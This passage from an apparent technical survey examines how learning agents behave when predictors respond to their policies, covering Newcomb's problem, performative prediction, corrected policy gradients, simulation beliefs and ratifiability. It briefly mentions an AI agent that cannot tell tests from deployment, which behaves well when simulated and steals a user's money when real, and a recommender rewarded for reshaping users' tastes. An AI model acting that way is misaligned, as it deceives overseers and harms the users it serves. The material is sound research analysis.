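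This method would also work for the Tempting Button, where it would add the simulated pushes to the learner's data. But it requires access to the simulated choices, and a rival trying to predict the agent would have no reason to share them.

#### Perturb the whole policy

The remaining method is to change the policy slightly, measure how well it does, and compare the results. This needs neither a formula nor a record of simulations. Evolution strategies, for example, add random noise to all of a network's weights at once, measure each altered network's average return over whole episodes, and move the weights towards the alterations that did best.

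In Newcomb's problem, suppose the current policy is p = 0.5 and the engineer tries 0.6 and 0.4. On average, p = 0.6 earns 8 and p = 0.4 earns 7, so the estimated slope is (8 − 7)/0.2 = 5, which is correct.

However, the predictor has to forecast the policy that the engineer is testing. If it bases its forecast on the unperturbed policy, the opaque box is full half the time in both tests. Then p = 0.6 earns 5 + 5 · 0.4 = 7, and p = 0.4 earns 5 + 5 · 0.6 = 8. The estimated slope is again −5, as with REINFORCE. This could easily happen if engineers test many altered networks in parallel while the predictor studies only the published version.

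A slow predictor causes the same problem. Suppose that by the time the engineer measures the payoffs, the forecast has moved a fraction k of the way from the old policy to the one under test. The measured slope is then 10k − 5, which has the right sign only if k is more than ½. If the predictor closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each round, k first exceeds ½ after seven rounds.

The comparison is also noisy. The return of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 5.5 under both policies, so the engineer needs about 240 episodes under each policy for the difference of 1 to equal two standard errors. With millions of weights, she also has to try many directions, since each comparison gives the slope in only one direction.

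Bell and colleagues mention a related option, which is to train a model to predict expected utility from the policy itself. Other researchers had tried this in ordinary environments. An algorithm could then adjust the policy to increase the predicted utility, but Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

### Retraining and performative prediction

Statisticians face the same problem when people act on their predictions. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for it in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model with parameters θ leads to a distribution of data D(θ), and its performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

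PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice in PR, so its slope has one part from changing the model while the data stay fixed and another from changing the data. A performatively optimal model minimises PR. A performatively stable model minimises the risk on the data it produces, so retraining on fresh data leaves it unchanged. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that neither property implies the other in general, so an optimal model may not be the best model for its own data.

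Suppose a rating agency announces a probability θ that a certain kind of firm will survive the year. Lenders act on the rating, so such a firm survives with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6θ. The agency's loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 if the firm survives and 0 if it fails.

For fixed data, the best forecast is θ = q. If the agency starts at θ = 0 and retrains every year, its forecasts are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and so on, and they converge to 0.5. That forecast is stable and perfectly accurate, since half of the firms then survive. But the performative risk is

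PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ²

which is 0.25 at θ = 0.5 and 0.2 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1. Retraining has led to the forecast with the highest expected loss of all. At θ = 0.6, the slope of the loss is +0.08 if the data stay fixed and −0.12 from the lenders' response. Gradient descent without the response term therefore lowers θ to 0.5, whereas with it θ rises to 1.

This example also shows why one might want to leave out the response term. The agency reduces its loss by announcing that firms are certain to fail, or certain to survive, because lenders then make the outcome more predictable. A recommender system trained on the full gradient would similarly be rewarded for changing its users' tastes to make them easier to satisfy.

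Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough. They also show that under the same conditions PR can curve downwards, as it does for the agency, even though the loss on any fixed data set curves upwards. In some cases they identify, a stable model comes close to minimising PR, and a quadratic penalty on the parameters can help create such a case.

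Newcomb's problem has the same structure but a larger gap. For any fixed chance that the box is full, the best policy is to two-box, so retraining reaches two-boxing after one round and stays there, with a utility of 5 instead of 10. Ordinary REINFORCE reaches the same policy in small steps, because each update uses data from the current policy but ignores how changing the policy will change the data.

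Later work aimed for the optimum directly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found conditions in *Outside the Echo Chamber* under which PR is convex, so that a descent method cannot get stuck at a minimum that is only local. According to the overview in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022), the algorithm of Miller et al. first learns a model of how the data respond and then descends the estimated risk. Another method estimates the gradient of PR directly, but its convergence proof assumes that PR is convex, which is hard to verify.

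All of these methods treat the response as a fixed function of the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so the optimum moves over time. Methods that perturb the deployed model still have guarantees in this setting, but they bound the total loss relative to the moving optimum.

### Corrected gradients for reinforcement learning

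In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic extend these ideas to agents that take sequences of actions. They add a regulariser, which penalises extreme policies, and prove that repeated optimisation then converges to a performatively stable policy if the environment does not respond too strongly. They prove a similar result for an agent that takes only gradient steps between deployments.

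In reinforcement learning, both the rewards and the transitions can respond to the policy, and *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes stability fundamentally different than in supervised learning. It also notes that the assumption that the environment responds weakly may fail when the environment contains other agents, whose best replies can change abruptly or even chaotically.

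Two papers from late 2025 aim to find the performatively optimal policy, which in an undiscounted problem is the policy with the highest U. One perturbs the policy, and the other adds the missing terms to the gradient.

#### Perturbing a table of probabilities

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) applies the perturbation method to a table of action probabilities. Each random perturbation u raises some probabilities and lowers others in the same state, so that they still sum to 1. The algorithm evaluates π + δu and π − δu, each in the environment it produces, and multiplies the difference in value by u. Averaging these products over many perturbations gives an estimate of the full gradient, including the response term. The algorithm then moves the policy part of the way towards the policy that is best according to that estimate,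 while keeping every probability above a small minimum.

The proof assumes that transitions and rewards change smoothly with the policy and that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Under these assumptions, the algorithm finds an approximately stationary policy. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, so halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by about 16.

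For a stationary policy to be guaranteed optimal, λ, the weight on the objective's bonus for randomness, must also be large compared with the strength of the environment's response. Otherwise the policy may fall short of the optimum by an amount that grows with that strength.

A large λ also changes which policy is optimal. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 5, the policy that maximises U plus the bonus takes one box with probability 0.73 and has a U of about 8.7. The stable policy takes one box with probability 0.27 and has a U of about 6.3. Aiming for the optimum is better here, but both policies get less than the 10 that an agent gets by always one-boxing.

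In a simulated environment, Chen and Huang's algorithm reached higher values than repeated retraining, whether or not the values included the bonus.

#### Adding the terms to the policy gradient

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive a corrected version of the policy gradient theorem. For an agent with discount factor γ, they give the gradient as

E[ Σ_t γ^t { A(s_t, a_t) · (∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + ∇ log P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)) + ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t) } ]

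Here A is the advantage, P_θ gives the transition probabilities under the current policy, and r_θ is the reward. The terms in P_θ and r_θ make up the environment response.

If A is the exact advantage, the formula is wrong because its transition term averages to zero. Once the state and action are given, A does not depend on the next state, and the average of ∇ log P_θ over next states is zero. A baseline has no effect on the average update for the same reason. The correct term multiplies ∇ log P_θ by the discounted value of the next state, γV(s_{t+1}). The algorithm itself avoids the problem because it estimates the advantage from the rewards that actually followed, which depend on the next state.

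To use the formula, an engineer must know how the transition probabilities and rewards change with the weights. The method therefore differentiates through a known predictor. Basu and colleagues analyse in detail a model in which the same parameters determine the policy, the transitions and the rewards.

They write that no earlier algorithm provably converges to a performatively optimal policy, although Chen and Huang's paper had come out two months before. They guarantee only that the best policy found during training falls short of the optimum by at most ε plus a term of order 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, all values lie between −10 and 10 and this extra term is of order 10, so the theorem rules out very little. They note that the extra term in their more general theorem disappears if the environment's response to the policy fades over time.

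The experiments are more encouraging but leave some questions open. The test environment is an 8 × 8 grid in which one agent proposes moves towards a goal and a second agent can override them for a penalty. The environment responds to the first agent's policy because the second agent adapts to it. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, the corrected gradient reached an average value of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus reached about 11. A repeated-retraining method stayed near 0, and a variant that reuses data from earlier deployments did not improve notably either.

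These values are hard to reconcile with the payoffs in the paper's description of the grid. The largest payoff is a penalty of 0.5 per step for entering a hazard, and overriding adds a penalty of 0.05. With γ = 0.9, no policy's value could exceed 5.5 in magnitude, so the reported values must be on some other scale.

Both papers compare their algorithms with retraining methods that aim for stability. A comparison with ordinary REINFORCE in the same environment would show how much of the improvement comes from the response term and how much from switching to a different kind of algorithm. Basu and colleagues, who presented *Performative Policy Gradient* at ICML in 2026, tested their algorithm on the gridworld, which they describe as the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning.

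## Treating predictors as simulated copies of the agent

A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because it regards the prediction as outside its control. But if the predictor simulates the agent, the agent can't be sure whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this argument for one-boxing in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A person could base the choice on anything, even the number of letters in a childhood friend's name. Aaronson therefore thinks a reliable predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the person.

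Cooper and colleagues ask whether, for any predictor or twin who reasons like the agent, there are beliefs about being a simulation that make CDT endorse the ex ante optimal policy. They find such beliefs whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the policy and all the copies randomise independently. Without these conditions, there may be no reasonable beliefs that lead CDT to endorse that policy.

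### Simulation beliefs in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

½ · 1,000,000 − ½ · 1,000 = $499,500

With these payoffs, CDT recommends one-boxing if the agent's credence (degree of belief) that it is being simulated exceeds 1/1001.

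Ex ante, always one-boxing beats always two-boxing by $999,000. This is exactly twice the advantage calculated with generalised thirding, because generalised thirding divides the slope of U by the expected number of decisions, and the agent decides twice, once in the simulation and once at the boxes.

To model a predictor that is right only 75% of the time, Cooper and colleagues imagine that it tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails, and generalised thirding gives each of these a credence of 1/3. One-boxing is then better by ⅓ · 1,000,000 − ⅔ · 1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the expected number of decisions, 3/2, gives $499,000, which is again the difference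 between the ex ante values of one-boxing ($750,000) and two-boxing ($251,000).

A halver would have a credence of only 1/4 in being simulated. That makes no difference to the choice here, but it would if the transparent box held $400,000. One-boxing would still have the higher ex ante expected value, $750,000 compared with $650,000, and a thirder would calculate its advantage over two-boxing as ⅓ · 1,000,000 − ⅔ · 400,000 ≈ +$66,667. A halver would calculate it as ¼ · 1,000,000 − ¾ · 400,000 = −$50,000 and take both boxes.

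### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues cover other predictors with a dependence function F, which maps the agent's policy to the policy of a "dependant", meaning anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. (This F is unrelated to F(I), the expected number of visits to an information set.) If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the perfect predictor has F(p) = p and the 75% predictor has F(p) = ¼ + ½p. The dependence need not be causal. In the problem of the two bank robbers, Dorothea doesn't influence her twin Theodora, but she regards her own policy as evidence about what Theodora does.

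Dorothea keeps silent with probability p, and she thinks that Theodora keeps silent on each of her two wakings with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

If we draw three independent choices from Dorothea's policy, at least two are silence with probability 3p² − 2p³. Since F(p) equals 1/6 + ⅔(3p² − 2p³), Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Nobody in the story actually simulates anyone, but two wakings would correspond to six simulations alongside one real Dorothea. Generalised thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated and 1/7 in being the real Dorothea.

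She can now compare silence with testifying as a CDT agent would:

- If she is herself, silence costs her 2.
- If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Silence then raises the probability that Theodora keeps silent at that waking by ⅔. Dorothea gains 3 from this if Theodora also keeps silent at the other waking, which has probability F(p). On average, silence gains her 3 · ⅔ · 2p(1 − p) · F(p) = 4p(1 − p)F(p).

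The overall advantage of silence is (6/7) · 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) · 2. This is 1/7 of the slope of U, so CDT endorses all three stationary policies on the twins' curve, including the worst (p ≈ 0.36) and the best (p ≈ 0.88).

### From exact simulations to slopes

An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial, because the probability of any sequence of N sampled choices is a product of N probabilities. For two actions, Cooper and colleagues prove that a nonconstant polynomial F has such a model exactly when 0 < F(p) < 1 whenever 0 < p < 1. The function 4p(1 − p) fails because it reaches 1 at p = ½. It is 0 at p = 0, so the dependant must never act when all N samples are "don't act". At p = ½ all N samples are "don't act" with probability 2^(−N), so the dependant can't be certain to act, as F(½) = 1 requires.

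A second version of the twins' problem involves a function that is not a polynomial. Dorothea takes a medicine that, with probability 0.2, confuses her and makes her choose at random, so she keeps silent with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora keeps silent at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), and so at both wakings with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea's expected utility is U(p) = 2.1 + 0.8p, so the best policy is p = 1.

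A finite number of samples can't reproduce a square root exactly, but a large number can come close. Suppose Theodora draws N choices from Dorothea's policy at each waking, calculates the fraction that are silence, and applies the square-root formula to that fraction. For large N, CDT endorses only p = 1.

The same construction works for any continuous F. As N grows, the optimal policies of the approximate problems converge to optimal policies of the real one. CDT endorses each of these policies in its own approximate problem, so some sequence of endorsed policies converges to the real optimum.

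This result is weaker than it sounds because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, an approximation can stay very close to F and still have tiny ripples. Each ripple can create new points where the slope is zero, and CDT endorses those too. With suitably chosen ripples, any policy is the limit of endorsed policies.

#### Matching the slope at one policy

Cooper and colleagues require the model to match the value and slope of F only at the policy the agent expects to follow, so ripples in F are not a problem, and a different policy may need different simulations. In the medicine problem at p = 1, F is about 0.949 and its slope is about 0.422. A single simulation per waking reproduces both numbers if Theodora keeps silent with probability 0.949 when the simulation does and 0.527 when it testifies. Such a local model exists at a policy exactly when F is differentiable there, meaning that F looks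 like a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more actions) when viewed closely enough.

Their last method, "generalised generalised thirding" (GGT), does without simulations. It gives each dependant a weight ρ and, for each action a, a distribution τ(a) over what the dependant does. These must satisfy, for small ε,

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε · ρ · (Σ_a π′(a) τ(a) − F(π))

When the agent shifts its policy slightly towards a, the dependant's policy shifts towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. The agent's credence in being a particular dependant is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that dependant acts. Supposing it is that dependant, the agent assumes that choosing a makes the dependant act according to τ(a).

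For the medicine problem, the paper uses a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea, who acts once, and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. The different models lead to the same choice at p = 1:

| Model of Theodora | Dorothea's credence in being herself | Advantage of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples per waking | 1/201 | 0.004 |
| 1 sample per waking, matched at p = 1 | 1/3 | 0.267 |
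| GGT with weights 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 0.167 |

Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is differentiable, CDT with GGT endorses exactly the stationary policies of U, which include every ex ante optimal policy. The same equivalence already held for forgetful agents, and this result extends it to predictors. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) defines a CDT equilibrium as a stationary policy of ex ante expected utility.

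### Why a gradient needs the same condition

When the agent's policy affects the outcome only through its dependants, the chain rule gives

dU/dp = Σ_j (∂U/∂F_j) · F_j′(p)

The first factor is the effect of changing dependant j's behaviour while everything else stays the same, which is what a CDT agent would calculate if it believed it was dependant j. The second factor is how fast the dependant's behaviour changes with the policy, and it exists only if F_j is differentiable.

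In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, where the boxes hold 5 and 10 and F(p) = p, one-boxing loses 5 if the agent is real and gains 10 if it is simulated. The loss is the score-function term of the gradient and the gain is the environment-response term, so the slope is +5. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated values one-boxing at +2.5, half that slope.

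Cooper and colleagues do not discuss learning, so the following is an inference from their theorem. If training follows the full gradient and adjusts the probabilities directly, it can settle only on policies that CDT with GGT endorses. Ordinary REINFORCE omits the response term, so it searches for a policy that a CDT agent certain of being real would endorse. The learner needs no beliefs about simulations in either case.

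### When no reasonable beliefs work

Suppose a predictor examined an agent yesterday and poisoned a bottle of wine if it foresaw any chance that the agent would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining 0 and poisoned wine −100. A policy of drinking with probability p has expected utility U(p) = −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

But an agent with this policy can infer that the wine is safe, so if the agent is real, it would rather drink. If the agent is the predictor's simulation, its choice decides whether the predictor poisons the wine, but the poison doesn't affect utility because the real agent won't drink the wine. An agent with any credence in being real will therefore want to depart from the best policy.

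Cooper and colleagues use this example to prove that CDT can't always endorse the optimal policy if the agent's beliefs are "faithful" and not "fanciful". An agent with faithful beliefs gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and treats its taking an action as making that copy more likely to take it. An agent with fanciful beliefs gives credence to situations that its own policy rules out. It could abstain because it thought the wine in front of it might be poisoned, and a probability just above 1/101 would be enough.

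Fanciful beliefs don't solve the general problem, though. In another example from the paper, the environment rounds p down to a multiple of 1/n before acting on it. For CDT to endorse the best policy whatever the payoffs, the agent would have to believe that its choice of action makes no difference. CDT would then endorse every policy that randomises, however small the rounding.

#### Copies that share their random choices

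The positive results also assume that copies of the agent randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why by adapting a problem from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), a problem in which following CDT loses money on average. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation declined.

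If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, taking each box half the time earns ½ · 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average. If they instead always make the same random choice, like two runs of a program with the same random seed, any box the agent takes will be empty, so its best policy is to decline. But an agent that expects to decline thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box. Taking a box then looks worth $0.50 if the agent is real, and its choice doesn't matter if it is simulated, so CDT doesn't endorse declining. The same holds whatever the agent expects to choose, because it will always think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the money.

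Gradient training would do better than CDT in both problems, although the paper doesn't make this comparison. A softmax policy always has some chance of drinking, so the wine is always poisoned and ordinary REINFORCE learns to drink less and less. In the problem with the shared seed, every episode in which the agent takes a box earns −$1, so REINFORCE learns to decline. The examples therefore show a limit on what CDT can justify with beliefs about simulations, but they don't prevent gradient training from learning the best policy.

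### Are the beliefs reasonable?

Sometimes an agent may actually be in a simulation. An AI agent, for example, may be unable to tell tests from deployment. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) considers such an agent, whose task is to manage a user's money. One can model the simulated and real agents as two teammates, but only if their roles are assigned at random and neither knows which role it has. Otherwise the team could have the simulated player invest the money and the real one steal it.

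*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) accepts the argument for one-boxing when the agent knows that the predictor simulates its thoughts. But it doubts that near-perfect simulation of a human is a reasonable assumption, and it leaves open whether humans and AIs should make the same choice.

Most predictors in these problems don't need to simulate anyone. For such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should decide whether to identify with something based only on how it behaves or functions. If the agent believes that a prediction will always match its own action, perhaps it should treat the prediction as a copy of itself. They also require that the agent's beliefs not depend on its utilities, so that nobody can adjust the beliefs to suit the payoffs.

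This argument is more persuasive for an exact copy than for Theodora, whose behaviour only partly follows Dorothea's. It also doesn't determine the credences. In the first twins' problem, we could add a fourth simulation to each waking and have Theodora ignore it. Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but CDT would still endorse the same policies. The values 1/201, 1/3 and 1/6 in the table look more like different ways of representing the same slope than competing estimates of some fact about where Dorothea is.

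The authors say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. For predictors that can read the agent's probabilities directly from its source code, they considered a simpler approach in which the agent's choice passes directly through F. They rejected it because its recommendations were unintuitive and could exclude the optimal policy. Philosophers disagree about whether results like these should count for or against a belief. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with the self-indication assumption against critics who think its bad consequences, such as accepting sets of bets that are sure to lose, are decisive. If beliefs should depend only on evidence, the good policies that GGT supports are no reason to adopt it.

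The result also depends on whether a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money. The Future of Humanity Institute's *anthropic decision theory tech report* emphasises that copies reach different decisions depending on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. If a simulated agent cared only about what it received, it would gain nothing by filling the box. The even-credence calculation would then become ½ · 0 − ½ · 1,000 = −$500, and CDT would recommend two-boxing again. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all copies the same utility function over final outcomes.

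The beliefs can also conflict with what the agent sees. Suppose twins wear shoes of different colours, and each knows which colour is hers. For CDT to endorse the optimal policy, each twin may need some credence in being the other, even though she can check by looking at her shoes. The authors allow such beliefs, partly to leave open how the dependence comes about.

One could instead leave the agent's beliefs alone and change what it chooses between. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a form of CDT in which the agent evaluates policies by their causal effects, including their effects on predictors and simulations. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes ignore its own observations, though Barnett considers this an advantage when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances.

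## Agents that learn action values instead of following the gradient

Q-learning and SARSA, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, do not move the policy along a gradient. They keep a table of action values and derive the policy from it. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will get if it takes action a in state s. (Critics in policy gradient methods learn similar numbers, but only to help estimate the gradient.)

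When the agent takes a in s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · v(s′))

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the estimated value of the new state s′. Q-learning sets v(s′) to the highest entry for s′, while SARSA uses the entry for the action the agent chooses there. If there is only one decision, there is no s′, and both algorithms average the past rewards of each action.

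The agent favours the action with the highest entry, but it has to keep trying the others or their entries will go out of date. An ε-greedy agent takes the highest-entry action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another. A softmax agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where T is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost uniformly at random, and as T falls to zero it concentrates on the action with the highest entry.

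Learning action values works well in an ordinary environment, because an action's reward doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it. In a policy-dependent environment, the rewards the agent averages depend on the policy it was following when it received them. The agent can use the resulting table to compare actions under that policy, but not to compare policies.

### Why the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

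Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected return of taking a in s when the agent's policy is π. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest q_π in its state. They prove that if a value learner's policy converges at all, it converges to a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the policy converges to π∞. If the environment responds continuously, it settles down too, to the way it behaves under π∞.
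2. The agent goes on trying every action, so its table approaches the true values under π∞.
3. Suppose some action is worse than the best one by an amount δ under π∞. From some point on, the table shows a gap of more than δ/2.
4. The agent becomes greedier over time, so the probability of the worse action falls to zero. Hence π∞ never takes it.

The proof assumes only that, in the limit, the agent is greedy and its values are accurate. It therefore applies to neural networks as well as tables, provided the network's estimates converge to the true values. For tables, Bell and colleagues show that the values learned by Q-learning and SARSA become accurate in the limit if the agent explores forever and uses suitable learning rates.

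An agent that stops exploring satisfies a weaker condition, which Bell and colleagues call weak ratifiability. All the actions it still takes must be equally good, but an action it has abandoned may be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

The term comes from philosophy, where ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects. They hold that a decision is rational only if its act still looks best supposing one has made that decision. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. For a learner, the policy is the decision and the sampled action is the act.

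#### Existence and number

Every continuous environment has a strongly ratifiable policy. Fixing the environment in the state that a policy π produces gives an ordinary decision problem with its own set of best policies. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have equilibria, some policy is among the best policies for the problem it produces.

If the environment doesn't vary continuously with the agent's policy, there may be no ratifiable policy, meaning one that only chooses actions that are best given that the agent follows it. Suppose Death waits in Damascus if the agent is at least 50% likely to stay there, and otherwise waits in Aleppo. An agent that is at least 50% likely to stay in Damascus would do better in Aleppo, and any other agent would do better in Damascus.

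There can also be several ratifiable policies. In a coordination game from the same paper, the agent meets an opponent who draws its action from the agent's own policy. The agent gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise. If it chooses a with probability p, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, and so is p = 1/3, where the two actions are worth the same. Of all policies, p = 1/3 has the lowest U, at 2/3. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because a slight increase in p makes a look better and a slight decrease makes b look better.

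### Ordinary REINFORCE has the same resting points

Without the response term, the gradient counts only the effect of moving probability between actions while their payoffs stay fixed. If training adjusts the probabilities directly, it stops changing them exactly when no such move helps. At that point, every action the agent uses has the highest payoff of all available actions, which is the definition of strong ratifiability. With several states, the same condition holds at every state the agent reaches.

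Weak and strong ratifiability are equivalent for a softmax policy because it gives every action nonzero probability. So training slows down near the policy of always one-boxing but does not stop there.

So a value learner and an ordinary policy gradient method can converge to the same policies even though they compute different things. Their policies may change differently during training, and neither method is certain to converge.

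### A problem where the ratifiable policy is also the best

Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on Asymmetric Death in Damascus. As in the original problem, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if they meet in Damascus, but it now gets 5 if they meet in Aleppo. Suppose it goes to Aleppo with probability p, and Death, who has predicted the policy, independently does the same. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5p and staying is worth 10p, so

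U(p) = p(10 − 5p) + (1 − p) · 10p = 20p − 15p²

| p | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The only ratifiable policy is p = 2/3, where the two action values are equal, and U is also highest there. The slope of U is 20 − 30p. As in the original problem, leaving out the response term halves the slope without changing its sign. In Newcomb's problem, the response term and the rest of the slope have opposite signs, and the learner ends up at the worst policy. The learner follows the same procedure in both problems, so whether the result is good depends on the payoffs.

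The temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner 20,000 times for each value of c, in steps of 0.025, and 510,000 times for each of a finer set of values between 0.5 and 0.55. Each run lasted 5,000 steps. A run counted as a success if the learner's final value for going to Aleppo was at least 5.5, a threshold that separates the mixed policy (6.67) from always going to Aleppo (5).

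The learner succeeded reliably when it cooled slowly enough. The success rate consistently had a kink at c = 0.5, which the researchers do not think is an artefact.

A plausible explanation is that if the temperature falls faster than the error in the learned values, small errors make the agent nearly certain to choose one action. The error in an average of n noisy rewards shrinks like n^(−½). For a softmax agent to mix in the ratio 2 to 1, the two values must differ by T · ln 2, which after 5,000 steps is about 0.054 for c = 0.3 and about 0.010 for c = 0.5.

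An ε-greedy agent can't converge here if ε tends to zero and it explores forever. The only policy it could converge to is a 2-to-1 mixture, but the agent gives one city a probability of 1 − ε at every step.

### Learners that never settle

Softmax agents can mix, but that does not guarantee convergence either. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three actions in a cycle, and the expected reward of action i is

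π(i + 1) + 8,788 · π(i) · (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼)

where the second term applies only if every action has probability at least ¼, and the action after 3 is 1. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. The table shows what happens near it.

| Policy | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Value of action 3 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
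| (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) | 2.05 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.98 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Once one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, it looks better than them, and the learner chooses it more often. This lowers the rewards of all three actions, but the learner only compares the actions with one another. Farther from equal probabilities, the second term disappears and the best action is the one whose successor is most common, so the learner keeps moving around the cycle.

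Bell and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, a learner's policy in this problem never converges. The proof covers agents that explore forever, use the same learning rate for every action, and respond increasingly sharply to small differences in value, as softmax agents do when the temperature tends to zero. It also assumes random rewards, so that the learned values never tie exactly.

The uniform policy is also the best one in this problem. Its U is 2.03, whereas any policy that gives some action a probability below ¼ has a U of less than 1/3. The full gradient of U would lead nearby policies back to the uniform one. Ordinary REINFORCE should drift away like the value learner, because near the uniform policy its average update also makes the most likely action more likely. This is an inference from the payoffs, because Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods to later work.

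#### Rock-paper-scissors for someone who hates losing

Their other example, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, looks less contrived. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax agents do not converge in this game. They could not prove this, but they support it with plots of five runs in which the temperature was 1/log t. They also believe that ε-greedy agents do not even settle into taking each action a fixed share of the time. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agents kept switching between moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before.

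Convergence would be bad news for the agent here. Wins and losses are equally likely against an opponent with the same policy, so

U(π) = −4.5 · (1 − Σ_a π(a)²)

A policy that always makes the same move draws every game and so earns 0. The uniform policy, the only ratifiable one, earns −3, the lowest possible value. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 earns about −0.09 per game, whichever move it currently favours, so it does far better by cycling between moves than it would by settling on the uniform policy.

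Game theorists had long known of similar behaviour in fictitious play, where each player chooses the best reply to what the other has done so far. If the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would change alone). Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can instead cycle for ever, though it always converges in two-player zero-sum games. Bell and colleagues likewise note that some value learners find the optimal uniform mixture in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy.

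#### Newcomb's problem without convergence

Even if a policy never converges, the share of time the agent spends on each action may still converge. Bell and colleagues prove several conditions on these shares for problems with one decision and agents that are nearly deterministic at every step. If two actions both keep a positive share, they must be equally good when the agent takes each of them for certain. An action's share may fall to zero even if the action looks better whenever the agent tries it, as long as it is worse once it becomes the agent's policy.

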